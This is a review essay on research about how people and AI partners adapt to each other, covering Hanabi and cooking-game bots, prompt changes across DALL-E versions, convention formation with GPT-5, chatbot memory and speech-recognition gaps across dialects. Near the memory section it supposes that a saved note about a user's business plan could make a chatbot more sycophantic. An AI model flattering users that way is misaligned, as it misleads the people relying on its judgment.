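The claim draws heavily on a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues on Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Players work together to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses up one of a few hints to point out a colour or number in their partner's hand. The final score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, up to 25, and three wrong plays end the game.

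People in the 2021 experiment played a game with two bots. One followed rules a programmer had written, including conventions common among human players. The other had learned by trial and error in games with other programs. People preferred the rule-based bot on nearly every measure, although their scores with the two bots did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that people would give up points for a partner they could predict.

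A larger experiment suggests that the preference for rule-based bots is less general than it seemed. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play four games with one of eight bots and four with another, without telling them which ones. The first game of each set was practice. People earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. After each set, they rated the bot on statements such as "The bot and I have good teamwork", and the researchers combined six of these ratings into a teamwork score from 0 to 35.

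The linear correlation between a team's score and its rating was 0.35, so score can account for about 12% of the variation in ratings (the correlation squared). One of the eight bots chose its moves at random, and without it the correlation fell to 0.20 and the share to about 4%.

That link is weak, but the rating can't show whether predictability explains the rest, because "The bot is predictable" was one of its six statements. The researchers also measured how varied each bot's moves were. Excluding the random bot, bots with more varied moves tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.30. This comparison included only seven bots, which differed in many other ways, so people may have liked something other than the variety. Still, the result counts against the idea that people just want a partner that does the same thing every time.

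People did not always prefer the rule-based bots, either. This time, the two kinds of bot from the 2021 experiment received similar ratings, and another rule-based bot was far from a favourite. Some of the highest ratings went to learned bots whose training had discouraged private conventions. The simplest of these acted only on what the game revealed. It took a hint that a card was red to mean only that, which probably made it easier for a stranger to play with. People preferred the bots trained this way to two other learned bots that had done best with unfamiliar programs, and they also scored higher with the bots they preferred.

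People reacted strongly to moves that looked plainly wrong, such as discarding a card that earlier hints had shown to be playable. Among the seven non-random bots, each additional percentage point in the rate of such discards was associated with a drop of about 9 points in the teamwork rating. In games between programs, none of the seven made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of moves, so the differences between them correspond to a drop of at most 4 or 5 points.

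People could also press a button to mark a bot's last move as questionable. In 43% of the plays they marked, the bot should have known the card was unplayable, and in 13% of the discards they marked, it should have known the card was playable. These mistakes each made up about 1% of moves or fewer when the non-random bots played with other programs. They may have been more common in games with people, but people still seem to have noticed them far more than their frequency would suggest.

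### Four things people may mean by "predictable"

When people praise a partner as predictable, they may be responding to any of four qualities. They may be able to forecast its actions, as when a cook knows in advance where a kitchen robot will put the frying pan. They may understand its reasons, as when the cook can see that the robot put the pan somewhere unexpected because the usual shelf is wet. The partner may avoid visible blunders, such as putting the ice cream in a cupboard. Or they may have control over it, as when the robot puts the pan wherever the cook asks.

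Only the first of these is predictability in the strict sense. A robot that puts the ice cream in the cupboard every evening is completely predictable, and a cook may be able to predict everything a robot does without having any say in it. The button presses in Hanabi are mainly evidence about visible blunders, and they don't show whether people could predict the bot's next move.

*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of predicting a partner's actions from the effect of controlling them. In the study, 116 participants played the cooking game Overcooked with an AI partner whose settings could encourage or discourage putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. Participants chose the settings in some rounds, saw but could not change them in others, and did not see them in the rest. After each round, they rated the partner on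 a 21-step scale. The table shows how ratings in the first two conditions differed from ratings when the settings were hidden, adjusted for differences in score.

| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing the partner's settings made it seem more predictable, but the small gains in effectiveness and enjoyment could be due to chance. Choosing the settings clearly raised all three ratings. The researchers then compared the two partners with visible settings, adjusting for how closely people thought each had followed its settings. They found no difference in predictability, but people still rated the partner they controlled as more effective and more enjoyable.

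Each extra dish a team delivered also raised enjoyment by about 1.2 points, so having control raised it slightly more than one extra dish did. People tended to choose the controllable partner for a final round, even though they earned a bonus for every dish. But when a partner departed from its settings, people's ratings of its effectiveness and enjoyability fell further if they had chosen those settings themselves.

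McDonald and Gonzalez argue that people also used their control to make the partner more predictable. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when different settings would have scored as well or better. Doing so makes the partner's next move easier to guess, but it also gives each partner a separate job, so people may simply have wanted to divide the work.

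### An older debate about software

Designers of ordinary software argued about control long before these experiments. In 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated it in *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman wanted people to see what they were working on, act on it directly and know what each action would do, so that they remained responsible for the result. Maes defended programs that learn a person's habits and act for them, because she thought computers were becoming too complex for people to do everything themselves.

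In 2008, Gajos and colleagues tested part of this disagreement in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, using an interface that suggested commands it predicted people would need. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right and how easily people could anticipate them. Improving either made people more satisfied. Greater accuracy also improved performance and led people to use the suggestions more. To the researchers' surprise, the improvement in accuracy affected performance, use and some satisfaction ratings more than the improvement in predictability did.

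This gives Maes's side some support, because people valued an adaptive program that was usually right even when they couldn't always anticipate it. But people can usually ignore a wrong suggestion on a screen easily. A robot that guesses wrongly may already have moved the pan, so predictability could matter more when an agent acts instead of suggesting.

### Leaving the person something to do

An agent can also be good at a task and still be unpleasant to work with because it leaves the person too little to do. Mayer and colleagues tested five agents on 287 people in a game about catching moving targets. The person and the agent each steered a marker around a circle to earn as many points as possible together. Some targets were worth more than others, and only one player could catch each target. Each person played with two of the agents and said which they preferred, once with at most 5 targets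 on the screen and once with at most 15.

| Agent | How it chose targets | Share preferring it, few targets | Share preferring it, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Planned its best catches without regard to the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone any target the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Did the same, and kept to the half of the circle away from the person | 49% | 68% |
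| Delay | Did the same as Omit, but paused before choosing its next target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Did the same as Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent caught the most targets itself, but its human partners did worst. With few targets, its teams had the highest total, and the Omit agent's teams were close behind. With many targets, the Omit teams were slightly ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. A designer could therefore replace the Ignorant agent with the Omit agent, which people chose about three times as often, with little or no reduction in the team's total.

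People tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect on its own. When targets were scarce, people also disliked agents that caught targets they were already chasing. One participant said a preferred agent felt "less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

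This is different from wanting a partner whose actions are easy to predict. The Ignorant agent ignored the person's plans, while the other four adapted to them. People rated all five agents about equally on the statement "I understood the bot's intentions". When there were many targets, people choosing between two agents tended to pick the one they understood better, but this cannot easily explain why so many rejected the Ignorant agent. Like the insistent robot in the bottle experiment, which scored best and was trusted least, it overrode what its partner was trying to do.

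The participants apparently had little to lose by choosing a weaker team. Mayer and colleagues describe a flat payment of $5, while the Hanabi players earned more for higher scores. Someone whose pay depended on the targets might tolerate an agent that caught most of them.

### When the highest scorer is the favourite

In other experiments, people prefer the higher-scoring partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), 66 people played a burrito-making game for two minutes with each of three AI cooks. Players could see only the part of the kitchen around their own character, so they often lost sight of their partner. The researchers had trained one of the AI cooks to estimate where a hidden partner was and what the partner would do next. The other two used earlier training methods without this step.

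| Agent | Average score | People who ranked it first | Predictability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict its partner | 476 | 48 (72.7%) | 4.8 |
| GOAT | 370 | 8 (12.1%) | 3.1 |
| GAMMA | 356 | 10 (15.2%) | 3.3 |

People may find an agent that predicts them easy to predict because it more often does the job they have left for it, which is also what they expect it to do. People who have just done well with an agent may also praise it for everything, including predictability. The agent came first in all six categories of the survey, including adaptability and how well its role complemented the person's, so the ratings cannot show which quality people were responding to.

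In the experiment, the same agent seemed to be both the predictable partner and the higher-scoring one, so nobody had to choose between predictability and a higher score. All three agents had learned through training, so the result leaves open whether people would have preferred a rule-based cook. It does show that people don't dislike agents just for being learned when those agents work well with them.

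In an earlier experiment with 59 people, McDonald and Gonzalez also found that preferences matched scores. They compared their agent, which had practised many different styles of play, with one trained in the usual way by playing with copies of itself. Their agent scored higher in four of five kitchens, and people preferred it in those four. Together with the target game, this suggests that people usually like a higher-scoring partner if it also helps them play their own part. Preferences and scores conflict when an agent raises the score by doing the person's share, or when the partners' scores are so close that people choose between them on other qualities.

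An agent can also adapt and still be predictable. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to build small Lego models next to a robot arm that collected the finished models. One version of the robot always moved at the same speed along the same path. The other slowed down as a person came closer and changed its path to avoid anyone very close. People reported less mental effort with the adaptive version, and felt safer, more comfortable and more trusting.

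The adaptive robot varied its speed according to a simple rule, which the researchers explained beforehand and people could test by stepping towards the arm and back. People could then predict what the robot would do, and they had some control over it because moving closer slowed it down. An agent that adapted to a hidden estimate of each person's mood would have offered neither advantage. The experiment therefore supports only adaptation that people can predict and partly control.

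The adaptive robot was more comfortable to work with, but it moved at about 67% of the fixed robot's speed on average, which the researchers warn could reduce productivity by up to a third. Participants were not delayed because the experiment included enough waiting time for the robot to collect each model on schedule. On a production line where everyone has to wait for the robot, a job that takes three hours at the fixed robot's speed would take about four and a half.

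### Do preferences from short games last?

Most of these people had little experience with their partners. In the burrito game, they played with each agent for two minutes. In the Lego task, they worked with each version of the robot for 45 seconds, after trying it out for a few minutes. The Hanabi sessions lasted 30 to 90 minutes, split between two bots.

A short test favours whatever people already know, as with Graffiti and Unistrokes. A bot that uses common human conventions therefore has an advantage on the first day. That advantage may shrink as people get used to the alternatives, unless a software update changes them first.

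Preferences could also move the other way. People may enjoy choosing a partner's settings for a few rounds but find it tedious before every meal. Someone who enjoys a game in which the agent holds back may become impatient if the same agent makes them late getting home from work. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues with the cartoon robots, the share of people who preferred the predictive robot grew over the session, which at least shows that early preferences can change.

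Hostettler and colleagues found some evidence that the effect of a robot's adaptation changes within a single session. They measured people's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. Average pupil size did not differ significantly between the adaptive and fixed robots. Adaptation did affect how pupil size varied with distance from the robot, but when the researchers analysed each stage separately, they found this effect only in the first free trial. They conclude that adaptation matters most early on. The later stages included a different task, so the effect may not have disappeared simply because people got used to the robot.

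*Adapt and Overcome* (2023) surveyed 103 people about short descriptions of an AI teammate responding to incidents, and interviewed 22 of them. It concluded that designers could set the agent's autonomy according to how formal and predictable the team's tasks are at each stage of the work. So people may want different things from the same agent at different times. But what people say about an imagined teammate may not match what they would choose after a month with a real one.

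In a better test, researchers would give people two agents for several weeks, let them switch whenever they liked, and record which one they used. The final round of the Overcooked experiment was a small version of this, since people chose a partner and then had to play with it. A longer test would also let researchers see whether people's choices changed once they knew both agents well.

### When should preference count against performance?

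People's preferences matter even to a designer who cares only about results, because people may not use an agent they dislike. Suppose one kitchen robot saves 10 minutes a meal, but the cook finds it so irritating that they turn it on for only 4 meals in 10. Another saves 7 minutes, and the cook uses it for 9 meals in 10. The first saves 4 minutes a meal on average and the second saves 6.3. The faster robot saves more time overall only if the cook uses it for more than 63% of meals. A short trial in which the cook has to use both robots would not show how often they would choose to use each one.

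A preference can also reflect a problem that the score does not measure. People who disliked the Ignorant agent had noticed it taking targets they were chasing, which the team's total did not record. If a task is meant to be enjoyable, or takes up part of someone's working day, that experience matters in itself. A cook who would rather make dinner with a slower robot is not making a mistake.

The case is different when the consequences fall on someone else. If a doctor likes a diagnostic program because it rarely contradicts them, the patient suffers when the doctor's mistakes go uncorrected. The hospital should still care whether the doctor understands the program, because a doctor who doesn't may ignore good advice, which also harms the patient. But it should judge the program by how well the doctor diagnoses with its help, not by how much the doctor enjoys using it.

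Preferences also deserve less weight when they rest on a misunderstanding. A good move can look like a blunder to someone who cannot see far enough ahead. Siu and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, which people first took for a mistake. They suggest that developers either train agents to avoid moves that look wrong or have someone explain such moves beforehand. The first option protects the partnership but gives up some of the agent's best moves, which the second keeps if there is time to explain them. For example, a cook may think a robot is broken when it turns the oven off ten minutes early, unless it has told the cook that the dish will finish cooking in the remaining heat.

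## Who adapts when people work with language models?

People usually have to learn how to ask a chatbot for a recipe, an email or a computer program. The request they type is a prompt, and prompt engineering is the practice of finding prompts that get better results. Part of this is ordinary explanation, since a cook who wants pancakes for four has to tell a human helper too. But some prompts, such as those that tell the model to play an expert or to reason in a fixed format, work only because of how a particular model responds. These are closer to conventions, because another model might respond better to different wording. The person usually has to learn them, as Palm's customers learned Graffiti, while the model stays as its developer trained it.

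### Better models and better prompts

When a company releases a better model, results may improve because the model does more with the same prompts or because people write different ones. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by running prompts people had written for one model on another.

In December 2023, researchers had 1,893 people use an image generator to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. They randomly gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically. Participants didn't know which one they had. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts, and the generator kept no memory of earlier attempts. Each person was paid $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best picture was in the top fifth.

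A program scored how similar each picture was to its target. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. The researchers then swapped the prompts between the two models.

| Prompts written by users of | Model that ran them | Gain over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
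| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |

The better model alone accounted for about 51% of the improvement, and people's new prompts for about 48%. The second figure is imprecise, and the true share could be much smaller or larger than half. People had probably learned how much detail the new model could use, because their new prompts did not help DALL-E 2 (last row). If they had simply become better at describing pictures, the prompts should have helped both models.

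In 2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,857 people who designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a family brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. This time the better model accounted for about 93% of the improvement and new prompts for about 7%, which could be due to chance. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer, for little or no measurable benefit. A logo has no single right answer, so the model can fill in missing details in many acceptable ways. But another AI model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the logos, and it may have missed differences that a client would notice.

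The version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts tested whether software could do the adapting instead. GPT-4 changed each prompt, usually by adding detail, without telling the person. When people were copying a picture, this reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, apparently because many of the additions did not fit the target. The rewriting made no clear difference to the logos. Hidden rewriting may also make it harder for people to learn, because someone who changes one word and gets a different picture can't tell whether that word or the rewriting caused the change.

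### Do newer models need less prompting skill?

A better model can make effort on a prompt either more or less worthwhile. Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of a result as 1 − e<sup>−θsx</sup>, where θ is the model's capability, s is the person's skill and x is the effort they put into the prompt. If extra effort is worthwhile only when it adds more than k to the quality per unit, the person should stop at x = ln(θs/k) ÷ (θs). For a person with a skill of 1 and a k of 0.1, this amount of effort rises as θ increases from 0.1 to about 0.27, then falls.

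| Model's capability (θ) | Best amount of effort | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

The weakest model can't do much with a careful prompt. A somewhat better one can, so it is worth putting more effort into the prompt. The strongest gives good results from a simpler request. The numbers are invented, and if effort is less of a burden, the decline in effort begins with a weaker model. But the formula shows how one upgrade could make longer prompts worthwhile and a later one could make them unnecessary.

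For text models, several recent tests suggest that elaborate prompts are becoming less useful. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three generations of models on school maths problems. A prompt with strict rules helped mid-tier models avoid mistakes, but the most advanced model did worse with it because it followed the rules too literally.

The pattern varies between developers, though. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested five ways of asking for the same 218 pieces of code, using an older and a newer model from each of the GPT, Qwen and Mistral families. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model less than the older one, and sometimes made its results worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from worked examples, and the Mistral models gave mixed results. The newest GPT model tested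 was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the latest models.

*What Survives the Next Model?* (Mozumder, 2026) examined software tools that researchers had built around language models. For between 37% and 63% of the papers tested, a newer model with one automatically generated prompt outperformed the paper's tool from about a year earlier. Tools for writing or repairing code were easier to replace. The tools that the newer model did not beat gave the model additional insight into the problem, which a newer model could use even better.

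Explaining a task is different from learning a model's habits. A stronger model may no longer need the instruction "think step by step", but someone still has to tell it that a cook's oven runs hot. People who focus on giving the model relevant facts should therefore lose less when the model changes than people who have learned which phrases work best with one model.

Some popular phrases may never have helped much. Knowledge at Wharton reports a test in which telling a model to act as an expert, as chatbot makers often recommend, did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The test covered six models and graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. People can pick up a habit like this because good answers follow it, even though they would have gotten the same answers without it.

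### Who has the skill?

Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used its chatbot, Claude, for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports that people with at least six months' experience had a 10% higher success rate than newcomers, and treats fluency with AI as a new source of inequality. According to The Decoder, the gap was about 5 percentage points, and about 4 after Anthropic adjusted for task, model, type of use and country.

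The gap could have causes other than learning. Suppose half of newcomers succeed 60% of the time and the other half 70%, for an average of 65%. If everyone in the less successful half quits within six months, the experienced users who remain will average 70%, even though nobody has improved. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so experienced users may partly have learned to write conversations that look successful to Claude. Researchers could address these problems by following the same people over time and checking the results independently.

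The image experiments suggest that at least some of this skill is easy to learn. Jahani and colleagues recruited ordinary online participants, who adapted to an unfamiliar model by trial and error within 25 minutes. In both tasks, people with poorer results gained more from the upgrade than people with better ones, mainly because of the model itself. The researchers found no clear evidence that the benefit of new prompts went mostly to the best performers. These results are encouraging, but people get immediate feedback when they prompt for pictures. Someone who asks for legal advice may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so they may learn much less from practice.

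### Do models learn a person's words?

Two people who keep talking about the same things usually shorten their descriptions. They might start with "the person on one leg with both arms out" and soon say only "the skater". In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They used ten tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. In each of 50 rounds, one partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out of the ten. Both partners then learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure was described once in every ten rounds.

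The first experiment included 109 students, each paired with another student or with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, without knowing which. The researchers also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself.

| Pair | Correct in the first ten rounds | Correct in the last ten rounds | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

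Pairs of people started at 20 words. The model pairs started at 58 and became very accurate, but their word count hardly fell. By the end, two people used between 6 and 7 words for each correct choice, while a person and GPT-5 used about 43.

The researchers also measured the share of distinct words that two successive descriptions of the same figure had in common. Between human partners this share rose from about 23% to 43%, while in mixed pairs it rose only to 30%. For the model pairs it was about twice the human figure. That comparison makes the models look better than they should, because shortening a description lowers the measure. A pair that cuts "ice skater" to "skater" scores only 50%, even though it has kept its convention.

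People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Human pairs compared a figure to something familiar, as with the skater, in 68% of their descriptions. Model pairs relied on comparisons alone in 5%, and usually described shapes and angles, sometimes adding a comparison. People paired with GPT-5 often proposed a short name that the model did not adopt.

Human partners tended to keep a description that had worked, but when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, its wording was no closer to the previous description after a success than after a failure. People adapted too, but not always helpfully. They wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people, which left less room for short names to develop.

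In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether style was the problem by telling GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became about as short as those of human pairs, and it tended to keep wording that had worked. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary GPT-5, but accuracy and shared wording both stayed well below the level of human pairs. Even so, 59% of people thought this version was human, compared with 12% for ordinary GPT-5 and 84% for real people.

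The researchers suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. This would explain why two copies of GPT-5 did so well. If both take a raised arm for a wing, "the one with a wing" identifies the figure, but a person who sees an arm won't know which figure is meant. The experiments used only one model, on a low reasoning setting, and the result may not hold for two different models or for objects that people and models already see alike. Jones and colleagues also discuss related work by Zeng and colleagues, in which mixed pairs failed to form conventions but so did pairs of models, so there is better evidence that mixed pairs do poorly than that pairs of models do well.

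### People copy a computer's words

Older research suggests that people are more willing to change their words for a machine than for a person. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011), people took turns with a partner naming pictures and picking out the ones the partner named. Some believed the partner was a computer and others believed it was a person, but the researchers had scripted all the replies. People tended to repeat their partner's word for an object, saying "seat", for example, when they would normally say "bench". They did this more with a supposed computer than with a supposed person, and more when the computer seemed basic than when it seemed advanced.

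People apparently chose words they thought their partner would understand. If so, they may copy chatbots' wording less as chatbots come to seem more capable. In the tangram game, copying would not have been enough, because a person can repeat GPT-5's phrase about a triangle at the upper left without being sure which figure it describes.

### Training models to form conventions

A long description takes a person time to write and read, but ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for length unless the developer includes it in the training goal. Two research groups have tried to change this.

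In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character described something in full and later referred to it more briefly. They turned these into pairs of possible continuations and trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the shorter phrase for a later mention. They used other pairs to train the models to keep the full phrase for the first mention, because a listener can't understand an abbreviation before knowing what it stands for. The models also learned to put a special marker before anything they were mentioning again.

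The test was a word game not used in the training. The speaker had to describe one of four household objects without using its name, and each object came up six times. Over the game, the trained Gemma shortened its messages from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama from 48 to 42. None of the models without this training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more efficient. Human speakers got down to an average of about 17 characters, but this excludes the 35.5% of people who kept changing their descriptions, many of whom seem to have misunderstood the instructions. The listener was always a version of GPT-4o, so the game did not test whether people would find the trained models easier to follow.

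In a second test, the models completed replies to questions about official documents, such as rules on social security. The trained Gemma referred back to earlier topics more briefly than the original in 121 cases, and less briefly in 45. Most of the other cases were ties. The training barely changed either model's score on a general test of ability, so it did not seem to weaken their other skills.

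Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested their model with people in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. To train it, they had one model, the speaker, describe pictures to another, the listener, producing four candidate descriptions each time. The speaker learned to prefer the shortest description that the listener had understood over any that was longer or had failed.

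Over a game with human listeners and photographs, the trained model's messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end, people also responded faster to this model than to models that had not learned to be brief.

The model had to be trained for both success and brevity. When trained only for success, it gave longer messages as the game went on, and when trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's guesses were close to chance. The researchers warn that outside games, a system that recommends products as briefly as possible might leave out something the buyer needs to know.

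In these games the model always spoke and the person always listened, so the experiment shows that people can learn short names that a model introduces. It doesn't show that the model will take up names that a person introduces, which GPT-5 often failed to do. Training of this kind could make a model better at introducing names without making it better at adopting a partner's. A fairer test of mutual adaptation would have the partners swap roles, as Jones and colleagues did, and count how many of each partner's names stay in use.

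### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot can also adapt to someone without further training. Within a conversation, the program that runs the model gives it the earlier messages along with each new one. With a memory feature, the program can also save notes from one conversation and add them to later ones. A cook who has once mentioned that their oven runs hot can then get suitable baking times without mentioning it again.

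The saving depends on the note staying accurate. If the cook buys a new oven and forgets about the note, the chatbot may keep recommending times that are too short. The cook could spend weeks rewriting prompts without realizing that the note is the problem, much as people with the hidden prompt rewriter couldn't see what the image model had received. A list of saved notes that people can read and correct would help, although checking it also takes work.

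Within a conversation, a model can match the person's language without saving anything. Anthropic found in its January 2026 report that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. The company measured this itself, and the match doesn't prove that Claude adapts to the person. Someone who writes in technical language often has a technical question, which needs a technical answer whoever asks it. Asking Claude the same question in both plain and technical language would distinguish between the two explanations.

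The tangram experiments provide independent evidence that remembering earlier exchanges does not guarantee good coordination. The model pairs became more accurate over the rounds, which shows that GPT-5 could use the earlier ones, but it still coordinated poorly with people. A longer record of past conversations would not fix that if the model and the person interpret the same words differently.

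Human partners also seem to learn more than a list of names. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), 151 pairs of people described tangrams separately, played a describing game with other tangrams, and then described the original ones again. After the game, partners described the original figures slightly more alike, although they had never discussed them. The effect was stronger for figures that looked more like those in the game. A chatbot that stored only "figure 3 is the skater" would have no name to use for a new figure in a similar pose.

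Researchers could measure what memory adds by turning it on for some people and off for others over several weeks, then comparing how much each group had to explain and correct. They would also need to check what the chatbot had saved. A note that someone likes short answers can save time in every conversation, but one saying the person believes their business plan is sound could make the chatbot more sycophantic each time the plan comes up.

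## Who changes their speech so that a machine will understand?

People sometimes have to change their words when they type to a chatbot, and when they speak to a machine they may also have to change how they sound. Phones and smart speakers use a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text by estimating which words someone said. If it often gets someone's speech wrong, they have to repeat the request, alter their voice or give up.

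### How recognisers make errors

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, so it does best with the kinds of speech that are most common in those recordings. Many people in the southern United States pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. If most of the training recordings come from people who pronounce them differently, a southerner who asks to add pens to a shopping list may get pins instead.

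Grammar causes errors too. In African American English, "she be cooking" means that she cooks regularly. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites earlier research in which recognisers failed to handle this use of "be".

Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate. They count the wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript and divide the total by the number of words the person said. Suppose a cook says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the recogniser writes "set timer for tin minutes now". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%.

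The measure counts all errors equally. Writing "the timer" instead of "a timer" does no harm, while writing "two minutes" instead of "ten minutes" could spoil dinner, but each gives an error rate of about 17%.

Small differences in word error rate can also cause large differences in effort. Suppose a six-word command works only if every word is right, and errors fall on words independently. At a word error rate of 5%, the command works 74% of the time and takes 1.4 attempts on average. At 15%, it works 38% of the time and takes 2.7 attempts. The speaker with the higher error rate therefore needs more than four times as many repeats. Real assistants can ignore some errors, which narrows the gap. But a recogniser that has never learned a friend's name may get it wrong however often the speaker says it.

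### Has the gap closed?

The best-known evidence on race is a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), it found word error rates up to twice as high for African Americans as for white speakers of standard American English. Zion Mengesha, who worked on both studies, says in Newswise's *Machine listening making speech recognition systems more inclusive* that recognisers got four in ten of Black men's words wrong.

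Those systems are now old, and larger models might have solved the problem. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this for accents. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American English and the English of Vietnamese speakers. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the best recogniser for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points, and in the other, the gap had started to widen again among the newest systems.

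Some newer systems were much less accurate than older ones. On one set of sentences, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier OpenAI system for speakers whose accent came from Nkore, a Ugandan language. Meta had built MMS to cover many more languages, so some loss of accuracy in English was unsurprising, but the loss was much smaller for mainstream American speakers.

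Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. In their own reports on these systems, developers considered a variety of accents in only 12 of 61 evaluations. An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose 90% of the words in a test come from mainstream speakers, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% come from other speakers, with a rate of 25%. The average error rate is 7%. If a new version lowers the first group's rate to 3% but raises the second group's to 35%, the average still improves to 6.2%.

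This explanation is plausible, although the study doesn't show that better tests would have prevented the losses. Metzger and colleagues also measured the gap for the worst-served accent in each set, which is larger than the gap for a typical accent. With only 16 systems, they could have missed a modest improvement in the other six sets. They didn't test African American English, so the results can't show how much the racial gap found in 2020 has changed.

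Researchers are also studying speech recognition for people with speech and language impairments. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) cites a grassroots collection of stuttered Chinese speech and a case study of the pitfalls in auditing recognisers for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The usual advice to speak clearly may be useless to these speakers, because someone who stutters can't decide to stop.

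### What people do when recognition fails

Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 self-described speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and on the Gulf Coast. Participants could choose more than one response to a failure.

| Response | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 83% |
| Speak louder* | 73% |
| Slow down* | 71% |
| Do the task by hand* | 69% |
| Enunciate more* | 67% |
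| Change words or phrases* | 60% |
| Stop using the technology | 50% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 27% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 22% |

*These figures leave out Atlanta, where an earlier version of the survey had one broad option for changing one's speech. There, 58% chose it.

Liang and Wassink interpret "stop using the technology" as giving it up completely. But everyone in the survey reported using voice technology regularly, so some may have meant only that they stopped for the moment. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who presumably repeat themselves and speak up too. The survey shows what people do after the technology fails, but the evidence that some people have to do this more often comes from the audits.

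Many participants described dropping their dialect, which is different from speaking louder. Linguists call it code-switching when people move between languages or ways of speaking to suit the situation. One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "I put on my white voice when I use it".

Mengesha and colleagues found similar behaviour among 30 African Americans who kept a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight of them said they changed their speech to get better results. The researchers had selected people who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so that share is not an estimate for Black users in general. Of the 28, fifteen agreed that they had to change because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, while nine disagreed.

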